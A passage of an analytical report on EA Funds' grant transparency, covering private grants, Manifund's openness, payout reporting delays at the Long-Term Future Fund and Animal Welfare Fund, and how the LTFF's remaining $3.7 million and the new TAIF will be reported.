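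Earmarking could have more effect if it changed how the remaining donors behaved. In the example, people who give without restrictions might not like half of their money going to grants they cannot see. If half of them started earmarking too, 90% of donations would be earmarked, and everything the others gave would pay for private grants. Few people would want to be among them, so the fund might soon have to cut private grants or find someone willing to pay for them openly.

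Raising money for unreported grants separately from the start would be simpler. Donors to the main fund would then get what Parikh described in 2022. But a grantee with a good reason for privacy might have to wait, or go without, if too few donors supported the separate pool.

### Full publicity at Manifund and the TAIF's rule

Manifund, a platform that gives experts budgets to make grants with, publishes far more. *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants, some as small as $50, worth $5.1 million in total. It gives the project, the amount, the month and the person who chose each grant. Many entries include the expert's reasons, and some include a disclosure that would help a donor worried about favouritism. For example, one expert who gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure mentioned working at an organisation that had joint projects with it.

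So a funder can publish small AI safety grants in detail and still find people to fund. But people who stayed away because of the publicity don't appear on Manifund's list, and they are the people Bergal was worried about. Applicants who need privacy can also go to another funder if one offers it, so the best policy for one fund depends partly on what the others do.

The TAIF's rule falls between Manifund's openness and the LTFF's opt-out. Under the 2021 policy, applicants could choose privacy, and the managers stepped in only if they were uncomfortable. At the TAIF, EA Funds and the grantee must agree on privacy in each case, which could prevent the casual requests that bothered Zhang. The new wording refers to the work, not the person, so it is unclear whether someone with a career or health concern would qualify for privacy.

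The TAIF will still count private grants in its totals, which it plans to break down by cause area and grant size, among other things. If private grants appear only in those totals, donors will have to add up the public grants and subtract them from the total to find out how much was private. A separate line with the number and value of private grants, divided by broad purpose, would make this calculation unnecessary and answer the question Fritz asked in 2021.

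## Publishing on time

Most LTFF grants were public, but donors often waited a year or more to read about them. People have complained about slow reporting almost since EA Funds began, although at first there were hardly any grants to report.

### The complaint of 2018

*The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (Gaensbauer, July 2018) urged people to stop donating to the two funds that Nick Beckstead ran. Each had made one grant in about 17 months. The Long-Term Future Fund had given about $14,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on catastrophic risks, and still held more than $1 million. The movement-building fund had given about $83,000 to EA Sweden and still held almost $600,000.

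In April, the person responsible for EA Funds at CEA expected to publish plans for improvement within a couple of weeks, but had not done so three months later. Beckstead published an update that spring. He was a few months behind a schedule he had never made public, and he planned to recommend grants for all the money by 1 July. After that, he expected to make grants and update donors about once a year. He had no time to vet small new projects, so most of the money would go to organisations he already knew, but on its web page the LTFF still told donors that its manager tended to fund newer organisations.

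Beckstead replied to Gaensbauer the same day, saying that he had recently recommended grants that would use up both balances and that he would announce them once the logistics were complete. A surge of cryptocurrency donations had made the funds a higher priority. He had made few grants before then because Open Philanthropy, his employer, could pay for most of what he wanted to support. He did not plan to make grants more often, but he agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better, if CEA could find someone suitable.

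By November, a new team that included Oliver Habryka was running the LTFF. Judging by the dates on the EA Forum, it worked quickly. Applications closed on 24 November and Habryka posted the decisions on 2 December.

### Late grants and late reports

The LTFF was late in making grants for most of its first 17 months. By the time Gaensbauer complained, Beckstead had chosen recipients but not announced them, so the fund was also late in reporting. Donors could not tell late grants from late reporting, since in both cases they saw one small grant and a large balance.

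Delayed grants and late reports harm different people, though. Henry Stanley, whose earlier criticism Gaensbauer quoted, noted that the funds held their money as cash and earned no interest. Effective altruist organisations had also said that they valued a donation in a year's time 12% less than one received immediately. At that rate, holding $1 million for a year costs grantees the equivalent of $120,000. A late report doesn't hurt grantees, who already have the money, but donors have to decide whether to give again without knowing what the fund did with their last donation.

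A fund can report on time even when its grants are delayed. In June and July 2025, CEA and Effective Ventures paused processing of new EA Funds grants while they dealt with the merger. On 21 July, during the pause, the Animal Welfare Fund (2025) told donors about it and said that two grants it had recommended were still unpaid.

### How long donors waited

When a payout report covers many months, its grants have different reporting lags. The lag for the newest grant runs from the end of the period to publication, which is roughly how long the fund took to prepare the report. The lag for the oldest grant is longer by the length of the period. The table gives the longest and shortest lags possible for each period, with publication dates and estimated reading times from the EA Forum.

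| Grants covered | Published | Lag for newest grant | Lag for oldest grant | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, July 2021 round | 18 January 2022 | 5½ months | at least 6½ months | 17 minutes |
| LTFF, December 2021 round | 18 August 2022 | 7½ months | at least 8½ months | 15 minutes |
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | 2 August 2023 | 3 months | 19 months | 43 minutes |
| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 12 June 2024 | 2½ months | 13½ months | 13 minutes |
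| AWF, March to April 2022 | 25 August 2022 | 4 months | 6 months | 14 minutes |
| AWF, May 2022 to March 2024 | 26 June 2024 | 3 months | almost 26 months | 24 minutes |
| AWF, April to September 2024 | 27 November 2024 | 2 months | 8 months | 7 minutes |
| AWF, October to December 2024 | 23 January 2025 | 3 weeks | 3½ months | 4 minutes |
| AWF, January to March 2025 | 9 April 2025 | 9 days | 3 months | 6 minutes |
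| AWF, April to June 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 3 weeks | 3½ months | 6 minutes |
| AWF, July to December 2025 | 21 January 2026 | 3 weeks | 6½ months | 6 minutes |

The titles of the two 2021 reports name only a month, so the table treats all their grants as made in that month. If a round included earlier grants, donors waited longer to read about those. Award dates inside a report can narrow the range of possible waits. The last Animal Welfare Fund report in the table lists paid grants only from August to November 2025, so donors waited at least seven weeks to read about the newest and less than six months to read about the oldest.

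The long waits in 2023 and 2024 came mainly from the gaps between reports. The LTFF published its report on the period ending in April 2023 only three months after that period ended, less than half the time it had taken for the period ending in December 2021. But the report covered 16 months of grants, so if the LTFF made them at an even pace, the typical grant waited about 11 months to be published. By the same calculation, the typical grant in the AWF's April 2025 report waited less than two months.

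The date of the Forum post is the right one for checking these figures. The EA Funds website gives the LTFF report by Zhang and colleagues a "payout date" of 1 April 2024, the day after the reporting period ended, but the post did not appear until 12 June.

### The LTFF after March 2024

On 16 August 2026, the EA Forum's list of posts about EA Funds included no LTFF payout report later than the one dated 12 June 2024. The fund had published its earlier reports on the Forum, but none there covers its last 28 months, from April 2024 until it closed. Parikh did not explain the gap when he announced the closure.

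The managers still wrote for donors in that time. In late November and early December 2024, when many people choose where to give, Zhang posted a set of borderline cases and an argument for supporting the fund, but neither replaces a list of the grants the fund had made.

The grants database may fill part of the gap. Its entries run to 2025, but that range covers all the funds, so it does not show how many of the LTFF's later grants are included. A donor can filter the database for LTFF grants after March 2024 and compare the result with the more than 820 grants that EA Funds counted at the closure. EA Funds' notice *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* also links to a legacy page for the fund.

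### Why the reports were late

Part of the delay was deliberate. Bergal stopped requiring payout reports because the managers were overwhelmed with applications, and EA Funds relied on the database instead. Bergal hoped that managers would still publish reports voluntarily, but later admitted that this was obviously never going to happen without active encouragement, and still thought that making more good grants was worth sharing less reasoning publicly.

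The LTFF's workload had grown from about 35 applications a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Its managers generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. By the earlier estimate of 650 hours, explaining every grant in the 2023 report would have taken one manager more than a year at ten hours a week.

Effective Ventures, the fund's legal host, also influenced what the fund published. Readers of the 2023 report questioned a passage in its appendix describing which applicants the fund wanted. Zhang said that parts of the appendix were a compromise between the LTFF and others at Effective Ventures, so they might be less informative. Negotiating over wording presumably takes time, but Zhang did not say whether it had delayed the report.

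The need for donations may also have affected when reports came out. EA Funds published the 2023 report three minutes after announcing that Open Philanthropy would match small donors' gifts to the fund. Bergal expected reports to become somewhat more frequent as the fund raised more of its own money, but only one more came out, ten months later.

### What changed at the AWF

The AWF also let its reporting lapse. After publishing its grants from spring 2022, it made what Zhang, the main author of its next report, called a "conscious decision" to put evaluations ahead of public reports. It received about 30 applications a month, compared with 75 for the LTFF, so a heavy load of applications cannot fully explain either fund's lapse in reporting.

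The funds started publishing reports again when Zhang began working full-time for EA Funds and took over most of the writing. Zhang cleared the backlog at three funds within a month, posting a report for the EA Infrastructure Fund on 27 May 2024, the LTFF's on 12 June and the AWF's on 26 June.

That supports the staffing explanation. The AWF published again in November 2024 and has kept reporting since, but the LTFF, which had the same help, published no further payout reports. So one full-time writer was enough to restart reporting but not to ensure that it continued.

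The AWF's hiring of full-time fund managers doesn't explain the initial difference either. Two joined in May 2025, after the fund had published three reports in under five months. They may have helped it keep up the pace, but the full-time chair, Karolina Sarek, may have mattered more. In the report for early 2025, Sarek and colleagues said the main reason was a decision to be more transparent and communicate more often, helped by extra support and a simpler process. The fund was also trying to raise much more money. In November 2024, about two weeks before the first of the new reports, it published a review of its year and a post on how much extra funding it could use.

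These changes came close together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The AWF's workload did not shrink, though. It decided on 117 applications in the second quarter of 2025, or 39 a month, and still published within three weeks. A grantmaker that wants to do the same should probably make someone responsible for the reports and set a date for them, since extra staff can easily spend all their time on applications.

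### Short reports and detailed ones

The Animal Welfare Fund published its reports faster partly by making them shorter. Its quarterly reports explain a few grants in two or three paragraphs each and list the rest in a table. When it published its grants from April to September 2024, it left out results because the grants were so recent.

The June 2024 report came out slowly enough to include some results. One of its write-ups covers an $80,000 grant to a Brazilian charity, Fórum Nacional de Proteção e Defesa Animal, to check whether companies were keeping their promises on cage-free eggs. The charity had contacted 189 companies, heard back from 50 about their progress, and estimated that its work had affected three million hens. A report published a month after the award could only have described the plan. The delay did not help with a grant made in Ghana in November 2023, which has no results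 in the report because the work was still under way.

A detailed report can be published quickly when the round is small. On 23 April 2019, the LTFF published its reasons for that month's round in a post that takes about 47 minutes to read. The reports on the two 2021 rounds are about a third as long but took much longer to appear.

A fund can avoid much of the trade-off by publishing twice. It could list its grants with brief reasons soon after each quarter ends, then report the results of the larger grants a year or so later. The second report would take extra work but would not delay the first. Donors would also know when to expect each report, which was one of Stanley's requests in 2018.

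Even a good payout report is less useful to donors if the fund has changed by the time the report comes out. A donor who wanted to read the LTFF's reasons for its January 2022 grants before giving again would have had to wait until August 2023. By then, the fund had raised its standards so much that, by Bergal's estimate, it would have rejected 28% of its earlier grants from 2022. On the day the report came out, Bergal also announced plans to step down as chair. By December 2025, the newest LTFF grants with a payout report were about 20 months old.

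### The LTFF's last $3.7 million

No single organisation has promised to report on all the money left when the LTFF closed. The old managers kept control of about $2.8 million, most of it meant for Lightcone Commons, and the other $0.9 million was the TAIF's seed grant.

The Lightcone Commons share may be the hardest to trace. EA Funds said that evaluators rank projects and each funder decides how much to rely on each evaluator. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million from funders including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two large donors to AI safety. The LTFF could therefore have supplied at most about a fifth of the money, and may have paid only part of the cost of any one project.

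By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on its website. LTFF donors can start there, looking for both the LTFF's contribution to each project and the project's total. Funders on the platform can see all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit money, but the LTFF was the funder here, so someone who once gave it $100 does not get that access.

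Grants that the LTFF makes to existing applicants through its normal process should be easier to find if EA Funds adds them to its database. The TAIF's seed money will be mixed with new donations, so the fund's reports can show what it supported but probably not which grants the earlier donors paid for.

In the Lightcone Commons arrangement, Habryka was both an LTFF manager and the platform's founder. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its usual fees of 3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators, which would have been up to $140,000 on $2.8 million. The commenter who expected friends and former colleagues to receive some of the money welcomed the waiver, but thought bias in choosing grantees mattered more than fees. Nobody had replied to the comment by 13 August, two days after the announcement.

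The commenter seems right, because waiving a fee removes one reason to send money through the platform but does not address an evaluator's friendships with applicants. The AWF's June 2024 report includes a useful disclosure. In the write-up of a $64,000 grant to Rethink Priorities for research on farmed insects, Zhang reported working there when the fund made the grant and having no part in the decision. Another manager, Kieran Greig, had withdrawn from the decision. A similar note for each LTFF-funded project would show donors where the managers had personal ties and who made the decision.

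### The TAIF's first report

EA Funds promised to publish the TAIF's first quarterly report before the end of 2026. The report is due to cover the fund's work so far, the problems that remain and some measures of performance. At the launch, Lundin declined to promise response times and said the fund would give figures in a later report. He wants donors to judge the fund by its reports once they are out, not by its launch post.

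Web and news searches in early December 2026 found no first report, though the fund still had a few weeks to meet its deadline. It launched on 11 August, so even if it publishes on 31 December, donors will have waited less than five months for a report on its oldest grant. For every LTFF report on grants made after June 2021, that wait was at least five months.
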